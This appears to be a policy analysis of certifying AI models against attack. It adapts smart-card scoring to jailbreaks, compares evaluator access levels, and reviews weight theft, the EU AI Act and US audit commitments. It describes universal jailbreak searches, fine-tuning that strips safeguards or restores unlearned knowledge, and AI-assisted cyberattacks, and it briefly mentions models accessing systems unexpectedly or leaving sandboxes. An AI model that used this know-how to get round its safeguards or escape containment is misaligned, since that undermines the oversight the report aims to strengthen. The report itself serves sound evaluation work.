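The radius is usually very small. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter classified many noisy copies of each image and took the most common answer. For photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, they guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of images against changes of size up to 0.5. They calculated size by squaring the change to each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 1, adding the squares and taking the square root.

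A typical image in these tests has about 150,000 colour values. Spread evenly, a change of size 0.5 alters each value by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store. A 50-by-50-pixel sticker that shifts every value it covers by half the scale makes a change of size about 43, more than 80 times the guaranteed radius. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the physical attacks that are the main concern of the ISO/IEC 25959 proposal.

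A large certified radius doesn't show that the answer is right, either. In *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020), Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein altered images by more than the guaranteed distance but kept them looking natural. The model misclassified the altered images, and its wrong answers also came with strong certificates.

In 2023, ISO published ISO/IEC 24029-2, a methodology for using formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. According to a December 2025 draft of a companion ISO standard, these proofs cover conditions that vary locally, and statistical tests are needed to explore more widely because the range of possible inputs is too large to cover. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a report from the European standards organisation ETSI, likewise treats local and global robustness as separate criteria for deciding when to stop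 testing.

Distance is even harder to define for text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proves a narrower property. Its method deletes pieces of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. If the filter detects a harmful request when the request appears alone, the method will still detect it after an attacker adds a limited amount of text. The proof doesn't cover requests worded so that the filter misses them, which is how many jailbreaks work.

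### A jailbreak in the smart card table

Suppose several experts from different fields work for more than a month on a universal jailbreak for a language model. They use ordinary computers and public information. Once they publish a script, anyone can paste it into the model and get an answer within an hour. Under the smart card rules, the attack scores as follows:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
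|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 0 |
| Expertise | 7 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 13 | 2 |

The total of 15 earns no rating, so the model would fail at every level of AVA_VAN. Yet this attack is much harder than most that researchers have measured. If an expert develops each attack and a layman can then repeat it within an hour, the 30-hour attack on Anthropic's production system scores 10 and AISI's 7-hour jailbreak scores 9. The 10-minute attack scores 5 if a proficient attacker could have found the public weakness. AISI's 40-fold increase in expert time accounts for only one of the 4 points between the 10-minute and 7-hour attacks.

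A larger budget would not raise the rating much. If the experts needed more than four months and several kinds of bespoke equipment, but still no inside information or large number of samples, the total would be 22, which is only enhanced-basic. OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to about 80 GPUs running for a year, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Evaluators might rate that much hardware as bespoke, or lower because attackers can rent it. The table does not distinguish a search of that size from one ten times larger.

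The smart card table assumes that an attacker can work on a card at home for as long as necessary. If the developer of a hosted model blocks a published jailbreak within two days, a second attacker may never get to use it, but the developer gets no credit for this under the table. The ISO/IEC 25959 proposal suits hosted models better because it keeps the window of opportunity as a factor.

But the low score also reflects a real weakness in the model, because the experts' long search protects nobody once they share the result. Awarding more points for the search would hide that weakness.

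The table's scores are therefore mostly accurate for open-weight models, whose developers can't block anything, but too low for well-monitored hosted ones. A fairer score for a hosted model would add points for the time and accounts an attacker needs while the developer is trying to stop the attack. Evaluators could measure this by releasing a jailbreak under controlled conditions and timing the developer's response. They should also report the two phases separately, so that buyers can see how easy the jailbreak is to repeat.

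### Attackers with AI help

Common Criteria assigns points for expertise and time on the assumption that skilled people are scarce and work at human speed. AI models are making both assumptions less reliable, whether the target is a chip or another model.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) describes two new public records for factoring an RSA challenge number, both set in September 2026. Factoring such a number is enough to break an RSA key of the same size. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, and Lu and Weis used machines that would otherwise have been idle.

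The agents did engineering work that would normally take specialists a long time. The work still required many processors, and Lu and Weis work at AI companies, so the records don't show what a layman could do. But the savings would matter in the smart card table, because AI agents can now do much of the adaptation that used to require an expert.

Attack A, the earlier example of a side-channel attack on a new chip, scored 25 points, which let the chip pass AVA_VAN.4. Suppose an AI agent writes the analysis software, so that a proficient attacker can develop the attack in less than a week, where an expert previously needed more than a month. The identification score drops by 3 points for time and 3 for expertise, which lowers the total to 19, only a basic rating, although the chip has not changed. The 7 points for the measurement bench remain because the attacker still has to buy equipment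 and place a probe correctly.

Attacks on software have no such physical step. OpenAI's specialists asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. It broke into a browser in 29 hours, but that version lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. An attack on the core of an operating system took up to 12 hours. The model solved 86 of 226 other challenges from the security company Irregular, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

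The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested AI attackers on a simulated company network that had gone through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved it. AISI had turned off their safeguards against cyberattacks for the test.

AI can attack AI models in the same way. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, the expert hours reported in a published test will become a less reliable measure of what an attacker needs, because the tool may replace most of the expert labour.

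Evaluators would have to decide which AI model an attacker can use. If anyone can rent a model that helps with the attack, the fee is small and the model counts as standard equipment at most. If every capable model refuses to help, the attacker must either jailbreak one or obtain a version without safeguards. ENISA's rules allow evaluators to classify software as bespoke if nobody sells it, which would restore some of the points lost for expertise. Those points would disappear as soon as someone released an equally capable open-weight model, and the group that maintains the table would have to review old ratings after each such release.

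## Evaluator access and attacker knowledge for AI models

People who call an AI evaluation "white-box" may mean that the developer gave the evaluators the model's weights, or that the evaluators assumed a real attacker would have them. The evaluators' access affects how many weaknesses they can find, while the attacker's assumed knowledge affects which of those weaknesses should count against a certificate.

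Chip laboratories treat evaluator access and attacker knowledge separately. They read the source code, then score each attack by what an outsider would need to carry it out. The ISO/IEC 25959 proposal from BSI, the British standards body, links the two by reserving white-box attacks for high-risk products. But a laboratory could use a low-risk product's weights to find an easy attack quickly, and still score it by what someone with only the public interface would need.

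"Grey-box" is even less precise. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it for access to limited information from inside the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that uses someone else's model. An evaluation report is clearer if it lists exactly what the evaluators received.

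### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What evaluators receive | What they can find |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The same replies as a customer | Failures of the complete service |
| Interface with safeguards off | A version that doesn't refuse, or a switch for the screening programs | What the model can do, and which safeguard stops it |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each possible next word | Harmful replies too rare to appear in ordinary tests |
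| Fine-tuning | Further training on the evaluators' own examples | Abilities that earlier training hid but did not remove |
| Weights and activations | The model's stored numbers and those it computes for each request | Attacks that need a guided search, and internal signs of what the model knows |
| Training data and documents | Data, code, design records and internal test results | Tampered data, likely weak points and gaps in the developer's tests |

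The last row describes a separate kind of access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box". Evaluators can have the documents without the weights, or the reverse.

With only the public interface, evaluators often can't tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or is refusing to use it. Turning the safeguards off removes this problem, and the model's written reasoning, if the developer shares it, also helps evaluators tell the two apart. Limits on the number of requests through the public interface may also leave evaluators with too little data, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

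Output probabilities help evaluators estimate how often a model gives rare replies. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If a harmful reply starts with three words that each have a 1% probability, the model will start that way about once in a million attempts, too rarely for most tests to catch. Evaluators who have the probabilities can calculate this figure directly, but they have to know which wording to check, and a harmful reply can start in many ways.

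Access to the weights lets evaluators calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would change the output. An automated attack can then use the gradients to find inputs that produce a harmful answer, instead of guessing. Evaluators can also alter the activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger with text.

A model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions can only collect examples. An evaluator with access to the activations can train a small program to predict the user's politics from them. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics.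 However, this inference depends on how good the program is, and these methods are still under development.

### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access makes audits more useful even if customers can reach the model only through an interface. Queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input, and the results depend on which inputs the evaluators think of. Evaluators who can't separate a model from its filters may not learn which one failed, so the developer may fix only the examples the evaluators found and leave the underlying fault.

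The evidence that white-box access helps is strongest for image recognition, where attacks guided by gradients clearly outperform blind search. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't change by tiny amounts. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods compete well against language models and that people write some of the best jailbreaks. People in Nasr and colleagues' competition also did better than the automated search. White-box tools are still useful because they find different failures, such as those triggered by apparent nonsense that no person would think to type.

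*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests examine the system people will use, and this access carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since evaluators can use the weights to look for problems and then confirm them through the interface.

### Does tampering predict later attacks?

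In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether altering a model reveals how it will fare against prompts nobody has tried yet. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge of a subject, in this case biology with dangerous uses. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65.

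They attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks searched for text that would bring the knowledge back when added to any question, and these stood in for future jailbreaks. The other six tampered with the model: two disturbed its internal numbers, one deleted some weights and three fine-tuned it. The researchers measured success by the share of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly, where guessing gives about 25%. These are results for the original model and the best version from four of the methods:

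| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

TAR resisted best, but it made the model less fluent. The fine-tuning attacks needed at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

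On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The researchers repeated the comparison with an attack from AISI that most of them had no access to, and found the same result for 60 models. Tampering results also improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

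Tampering therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an outsider could extract, and that estimate can be far too high. Representation rerouting limited the best prompt attack to 28%, while fine-tuning reached 66%. A better prompt might exist, so the true figure for an outsider probably lies between the two. Resistance to tampering would be reassuring, but a model that fails the test may still be hard to attack through an interface.

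All 65 models come from one small original model, and many are successive versions from the same training run, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent models would. Che and colleagues also tested nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

### What outside evaluators get today

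Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues found that some also see the model's written reasoning, but that they receive little technical information and often can't verify it. Sometimes a developer only confirms or denies a statement. For example, OpenAI told METR, an evaluation organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

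Outside evaluators also have little time. They had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A laboratory would need about a dozen people working full-time for a week to complete the three person-months of attack testing that ENISA expects for a new chip.

Government evaluators can get more: AISI's tests described earlier included models with their safeguards turned off.

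Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make such differences clear. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. The middle level adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and some internal values, for significantly more capable models. The highest provides full access to the internals and comprehensive documentation. It is the closest equivalent to chip evaluation at AVA_VAN.5, where evaluators get the source code and design documents.

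### A model without safeguards as an open sample

Chip evaluators may use an open sample to find a weak spot, but they complete the attack on the real product and score the attack both with and without the sample. AI evaluators could use a model with its safeguards off in the same way.

A developer can turn off some safeguards by disabling a separate screening program, which leaves the model unchanged, much like switching off a protection in a chip's firmware. A version trained without refusals has different weights, so it is more like a chip with altered hardware, which ENISA doesn't allow. Evaluators can use such a version to learn what information the model contains, but they would have to confirm any jailbreak on the model that customers use.

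When a laboratory scores such a sample, ENISA's default is to treat the keys that load test programs onto some chips as public unless the developer states how it protects them. A certification body could likewise assume that the public can use a model without its safeguards if the developer won't explain who has that access.

An open-weight relative of a closed model corresponds to a sibling product. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 through white-box searches on open-source models, then used the same text on the closed ones. A developer seeking a certificate would have to list close relatives with public weights, and the laboratory would test whether attacks carry over. If researchers have already published the connection, evaluators might award no points for discovering it.

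### One jailbreak, before and after release

Suppose a developer lets a laboratory use a hosted model's weights at a secure site under a specific contract. ENISA would class this arrangement as sensitive. An expert with a rented cluster of processors finds a universal jailbreak in less than a week and confirms that it works through the public interface. From their black-box tests, the evaluators estimate that outsiders would need experts in several fields and more than four months to find the jailbreak. Once someone publishes the prompt, anyone can use it within an hour.

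| Factor | Weights, while closed | Public interface only | Weights, after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Expertise | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Open sample | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Identification | 15 | 16 | 10 |
| Exploitation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 18 | 12 |

While the weights are closed, the score is the lower of the first two totals, 17, which earns a basic rating. If the developer then publishes the weights, the score falls to 12, which earns no rating, even though the hosted service hasn't changed.

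Release also makes an easier attack possible. A proficient attacker can follow a published method to fine-tune the safeguards away in less than a day on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card. This scores 4 points for identification. Anyone who downloads the altered copy needs only a computer, which adds 2 points, for a total of 6. The attacker no longer needs the hosted service, so a certificate for that service could still cover the customer data it holds, but not what people can do with the model.

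Theft has the same effect if the thieves publish the weights. If the thieves keep the weights private, other attackers still have to steal or buy a copy, so the 5 points remain reasonable for those attackers. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), at least one leading model, and possibly a second, has already leaked and cannot be recovered.

### Weaknesses that outsiders may not reach

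The jailbreak in the example counts against the hosted service because the finished prompt works there, even though the evaluators used the weights to find it.

The decision is harder if a weakness appears only after someone alters the model. Suppose evaluators fine-tune a hosted model for 16 steps and it recovers dangerous knowledge, as in Che and colleagues' experiments, but no prompt they try has the same effect. If they conclude that the attack isn't practical without the weights, ENISA's exception would let the service pass, provided the weights stay secret and the developer formally states that customers can't fine-tune the model. The exception would no longer apply if the developer started selling fine-tuning or released the weights.

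This exception is riskier for AI models than for chips. Evaluators can explain why a profiled attack on a chip requires a device with a known key, but they have no comparable explanation for why a prompt could never recover what fine-tuning did. They know only that their own search for such a prompt failed, and a failed search proved to be poor evidence of security for most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

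But treating every such weakness as a failure would be too strict. In the experiments, fine-tuning undid every unlearning method that left the model useful, so almost any capable model would fail, including one whose screening programs reliably block the dangerous answers. When tampering brings dangerous knowledge back, a certification body could require a longer search for prompts that elicit it. If that search also finds none, the body could record a residual vulnerability and require a new assessment before the developer offers fine-tuning or publishes the weights.

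### A budget scale for stealing weights

A score for a closed model holds only while its weights, a fixed secret like a chip's key, remain safe from thieves. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five levels of attacker, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce with approximate limits for each operation:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
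|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups; also insiders with fewer resources |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
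| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

RAND also defines five security levels. A developer at SL3, for instance, can probably stop OC3 attackers. To set the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and estimated how feasible 38 attack methods would be for each kind of attacker. The methods range from using exposed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

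The smart card table doesn't separate the largest of these operations. Three specialists from different fields working for five months could score the same for time and expertise as 100 people working for a year. RAND's scale does separate them, but it rates attackers and whole organisations, not individual attacks.

RAND's levels also rest mainly on expert judgement. A developer can describe itself as SL3 without a laboratory first attempting a theft, and RAND states that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. However, the SL3 list does include tests by an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code, and a certification body could supervise these tests. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for AI data centres at the highest level.

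Money can be a misleading measure at the top of the scale because, as RAND points out, states develop tools once and reuse them, so another operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer.

Evaluators could use RAND's security levels to state in a certificate which attackers they assume don't have the weights. If a developer has reached only SL2, that assumption is reasonable for a lone professional hacker. But evaluators should assume that a criminal group with ten specialists can obtain the weights, and test what the group could do with them.

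### Access without handing over the weights

Developers worry that evaluators could leak the model's weights, reveal how to get past its safeguards or misuse a version that never refuses requests. An evaluator who works for several companies might also pass one company's ideas to another. Supervising outsiders takes staff time and can delay a release. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

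Evaluators don't need their own copy of the weights. One proposal is an interface that lets them run almost any analysis on the developer's servers but not download the model. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access and acknowledge that designing such an interface is an open problem. Some harmless-looking results, such as the weights multiplied by the activations they act on, could let someone reconstruct the model. So the developer would need a way to object to particular requests, and an independent party would have to settle disputes, as the certification body does in chip evaluation.

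Strict security makes such an interface harder to provide. At SL3, RAND allows access to the weights only through software that makes copying difficult and offers a few simple functions, but evaluators want to run their own code. They could write and debug it on a mock model to which they have full access, then submit it to run on the real one. The developer could inspect the code first, but evaluators would have to wait before following up an unexpected result.

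At SL4, RAND adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. This works well for weights because they are so large. A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so copying it at a million bits per second would take about 93 days, while an evaluator's scores and transcripts might take only minutes. But a speed limit can't protect small secrets, such as a jailbreak or a description of a training method.

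Evaluators can also work at the developer's site. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. The chip industry has a closer precedent. ENISA notes that evaluators can usually review a chip's most closely guarded information only on the developer's premises. Cryptographic methods might eventually reduce the need to travel, but Charnock and colleagues expect that they must first become more efficient for large computations.

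Documents may be harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone can pass on a valuable training method in a short conversation. The experts they consulted thought even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees, and evaluators who read about training methods would pose a similar risk. Developers can limit what each evaluator sees, keep records of access and require confidentiality agreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own staff may be a greater danger than evaluators, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

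## Standards, laws and auditors for AI testing

Parts of an accreditation regime for AI already exist, but most concern how a company manages risk. European standards bodies have drafted rules for testing whether AI systems resist attack, and six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. None of these measures yet requires an independent laboratory to attack a model and score the result by how much effort the attack took.

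### Duties under the EU AI Act

Many of the duties in the AI Act, a 2024 EU law, apply to "high-risk" uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. A robust system copes with errors and faults, such as a sensor that sends inconsistent readings, and a secure one resists people who try to change what it does.

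These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

Developers will assess their own systems for most of the listed uses. Only some uses require a notified body, an assessment organisation that a national authority has designated. EUCC, by contrast, does not allow self-assessment.

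Under Article 42 of the EU AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements its certificate covers, if the certificate was issued under an EU cybersecurity scheme that the Commission has listed for this purpose. EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme, could in principle be listed, but it certifies only products, and a hosted model that customers reach only through an interface is arguably a service.

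General-purpose models, including large language models, have separate rules. Developers of the most capable ones must test them against attacks and protect them from theft. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. The developer of a program that sorts job applications may therefore get a detailed security standard before the developer of the language model inside it does.

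### The draft security standard

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a draft standard, numbered prEN 18282, that is meant to help developers of high-risk systems meet the cybersecurity duty. CEN and CENELEC are two European standards bodies. The draft covers five kinds of problem:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a ready-made component used in training
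- adversarial attacks, which use an input designed to make the model misbehave
- confidentiality attacks, which extract training data, weights or hidden instructions
- flaws in the model itself

For each problem, developers choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. The draft also defines direct prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions to a system make it act against its intended use. This definition covers many jailbreaks.

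About four pages of the draft deal with testing, including clauses on which attacks are relevant, what testers should assume the attacker knows and which results are acceptable. Chip evaluators settle these matters with a catalogue of attacks, rules on attacker knowledge and a points table. The draft has no separate clause or annex for scoring attacks by effort, so a laboratory would need another source for a scoring method, such as the planned ISO/IEC 25959.

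The draft standard prEN 18282 aims for an "appropriate" level of security and offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. Common Criteria offers no such guarantee either, but a buyer can see from the AVA_VAN level how much attacker effort the product should withstand. Two AI systems could both follow the draft and differ greatly in how hard they are to break. Developers may also replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable if they justify the alternative in their documents.

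CEN and CENELEC opened the draft for comment in May 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of the German comment period. The Commission originally wanted the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. By October 2026 only one was out, and it covers quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC may skip the usual final vote if the comment round is positive, and deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They might therefore publish the first version with a gap in the testing rules that a security expert had already reported.

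### A protection profile for AI

A group of evaluation specialists wants to apply Common Criteria directly to AI systems. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), the summary of a talk given in Rome on 1 October, proposes a protection profile for machine-learning systems. The profile is modular, so a developer could presumably combine a common core with requirements for a particular kind of system.

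The group's main proposal is to apply ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to the AI-specific assets listed in prEN 18282. If those assets include the model's weights, an evaluator might try to break into the server that stores them. Most work on AI security focuses instead on exploiting the model itself, for instance by finding an input that produces a wrong output.

This would suit existing laboratories, because many such attacks have a clear result, such as whether the evaluator copied the weights. But a jailbreak doesn't require access to the weights or training data, so a system that protects both well could still answer a dangerous question when someone phrases it cleverly. A certificate based on this profile would need to state plainly whether evaluators had also attacked the model's behaviour.

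The proposal is early, and the Common Criteria community has not agreed on the approach. According to the description of ICCC's *Panel Discussion*, a panel at the same conference, current evaluation methods might not fully capture the security of AI systems.

*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for ENISA from before the AI Act became law, argued that AI is essentially software, so existing security standards can reduce some of its risks if developers get guidance on how to apply them. The study found no standards for the skills and tools of the people who would assess AI systems, and existing standards did not seem to cover measures of robustness. It called for the AI Act and the EU's certification law to work together so that national authorities would not duplicate each other's work.

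### American audits

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It included independent audits and protections against models gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, Gold and Talcott (2026) asked how anyone would enforce it.

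On 3 December the administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company has agreed to do:

| Step | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up a staff team that checks whether its models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
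| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene an independent board committee to check that the company is keeping to the accord (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline. The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that month to learn how a company works, but might have to agree on a price and scope before knowing what to check.

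The White House says the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This concerns what a model does on its own more than whether it resists jailbreaks. It is also one of the easier kinds of behaviour to test, since an evaluator can check whether a model left its sandbox.

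Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers (companies that build the most capable models) starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. The law resembles ones in California and New York under which developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit serious risks. Auditors will therefore probably check mainly whether a company follows its own framework.

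Such an audit can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it provides much less evidence of how well a model resists attack. If a framework promises only that specialists will try to jailbreak each new model, the company complies by letting them try, even if every attempt succeeds.

Three proposals in Congress would involve the government more directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compared them on 4 December 2026, when none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to product certification, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months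 to start.

### Comparison with the chip regime

The chip regime combines a defined claim, a shared catalogue of attacks, accredited laboratories, a supervising body and consequences for failure. The AI Act and the White House accord each have some of these:

| | Chips under EUCC | High-risk AI under the AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors examine | Resistance to attack | Design, documents and test results | Model safety |
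| Defined claim | Security target for one exact version | Duties in the law, with much of the detail left to standards and developers | Internal standards, due in January 2027 |
| Attack catalogue | Shared and confidential, with rated examples | Types of threat in a draft standard | None announced |
| Accredited competence | Accreditation, plus authorisation at the "high" level | Notified bodies for some systems, self-assessment for most | No requirement announced |
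| Supervising body | Certification bodies and national authorities | National authorities | Company boards and a government task force |
| Consequence of failure | No certificate, or a withdrawn one | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies | None set |

The AI Act has stronger penalties than Common Criteria. A chip maker that fails an evaluation loses time and perhaps customers, while an AI developer that breaks the law can also be fined heavily. But an authority must first prove a breach, and it is harder to disprove a claim that security is "appropriate" than a claim that a chip resists attacks rated below 31 points.

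US state laws also carry penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). OpenAI, Google and Meta could easily afford that, so the publicity from a fine may matter more to them than the money.

The largest technical gap is the lack of a shared catalogue of attacks. Without one, two auditors can both report that they tested a model thoroughly after trying entirely different attacks, and a developer could choose the auditor whose attacks it expects its model to withstand. There is also a gap in the claims auditors check. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and generally just require companies to have some kind of policy. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company's policy is in force even if the policy is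 weak.

### Who could test and audit models

**Accreditation.** The main international standard for AI auditors is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly. These auditors check whether a company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems, but they don't need to be able to successfully attack a model.

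ISO/IEC 42006 builds on the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. An AI testing laboratory could instead seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, as chip laboratories do, but the accreditation body would need a way to judge whether the laboratory's staff are good at finding jailbreaks. ENISA's detailed list of what a chip evaluator must know seems to have no established equivalent for AI.

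Such a test could copy the pilot evaluation that EUCC requires. The accreditation body could give each candidate laboratory a model with several known weaknesses and check how many the laboratory finds and how it scores them. The body would have to replace the model regularly, because the answers would eventually leak.

The UK AI Security Institute already finds universal jailbreaks, tests models before release and works with models whose safeguards are turned off. It has much of the skill a certification regime would need, but it can't test every model that companies put on the market. Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI faced the same limit with chips, so they supervise private laboratories that do the testing and issue the certificates themselves. An AI institute could do the same while keeping the catalogue of attacks up to date.

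**Private evaluators.** Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research specialise in testing advanced models. They get non-public access mostly through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can influence when these evaluators test, what they examine and what they publish. A small organisation may refuse the riskiest work if a developer could sue it over an unwelcome finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice.

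Chip laboratories have secure premises, experience with confidential designs and long practice in defending their scores before a certification body. They would have to learn new attacks, since skill with an oscilloscope helps little against a language model. A chip laboratory could lead an evaluation and hire AI specialists for the attacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar arrangement, in which a lead auditor takes responsibility for the conclusions and subcontracts specialised work.

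It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. A separate accreditation programme would have several tiers and endorsements for specialities.

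### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Its authors made these estimates in January 2026:

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Interface to several versions, with some safeguards switched off on request | Obvious dangerous abilities and failures of safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
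| AAL-2 | Months | Some internals, internal documents and staff interviews | Careless practices and selective reporting of results | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
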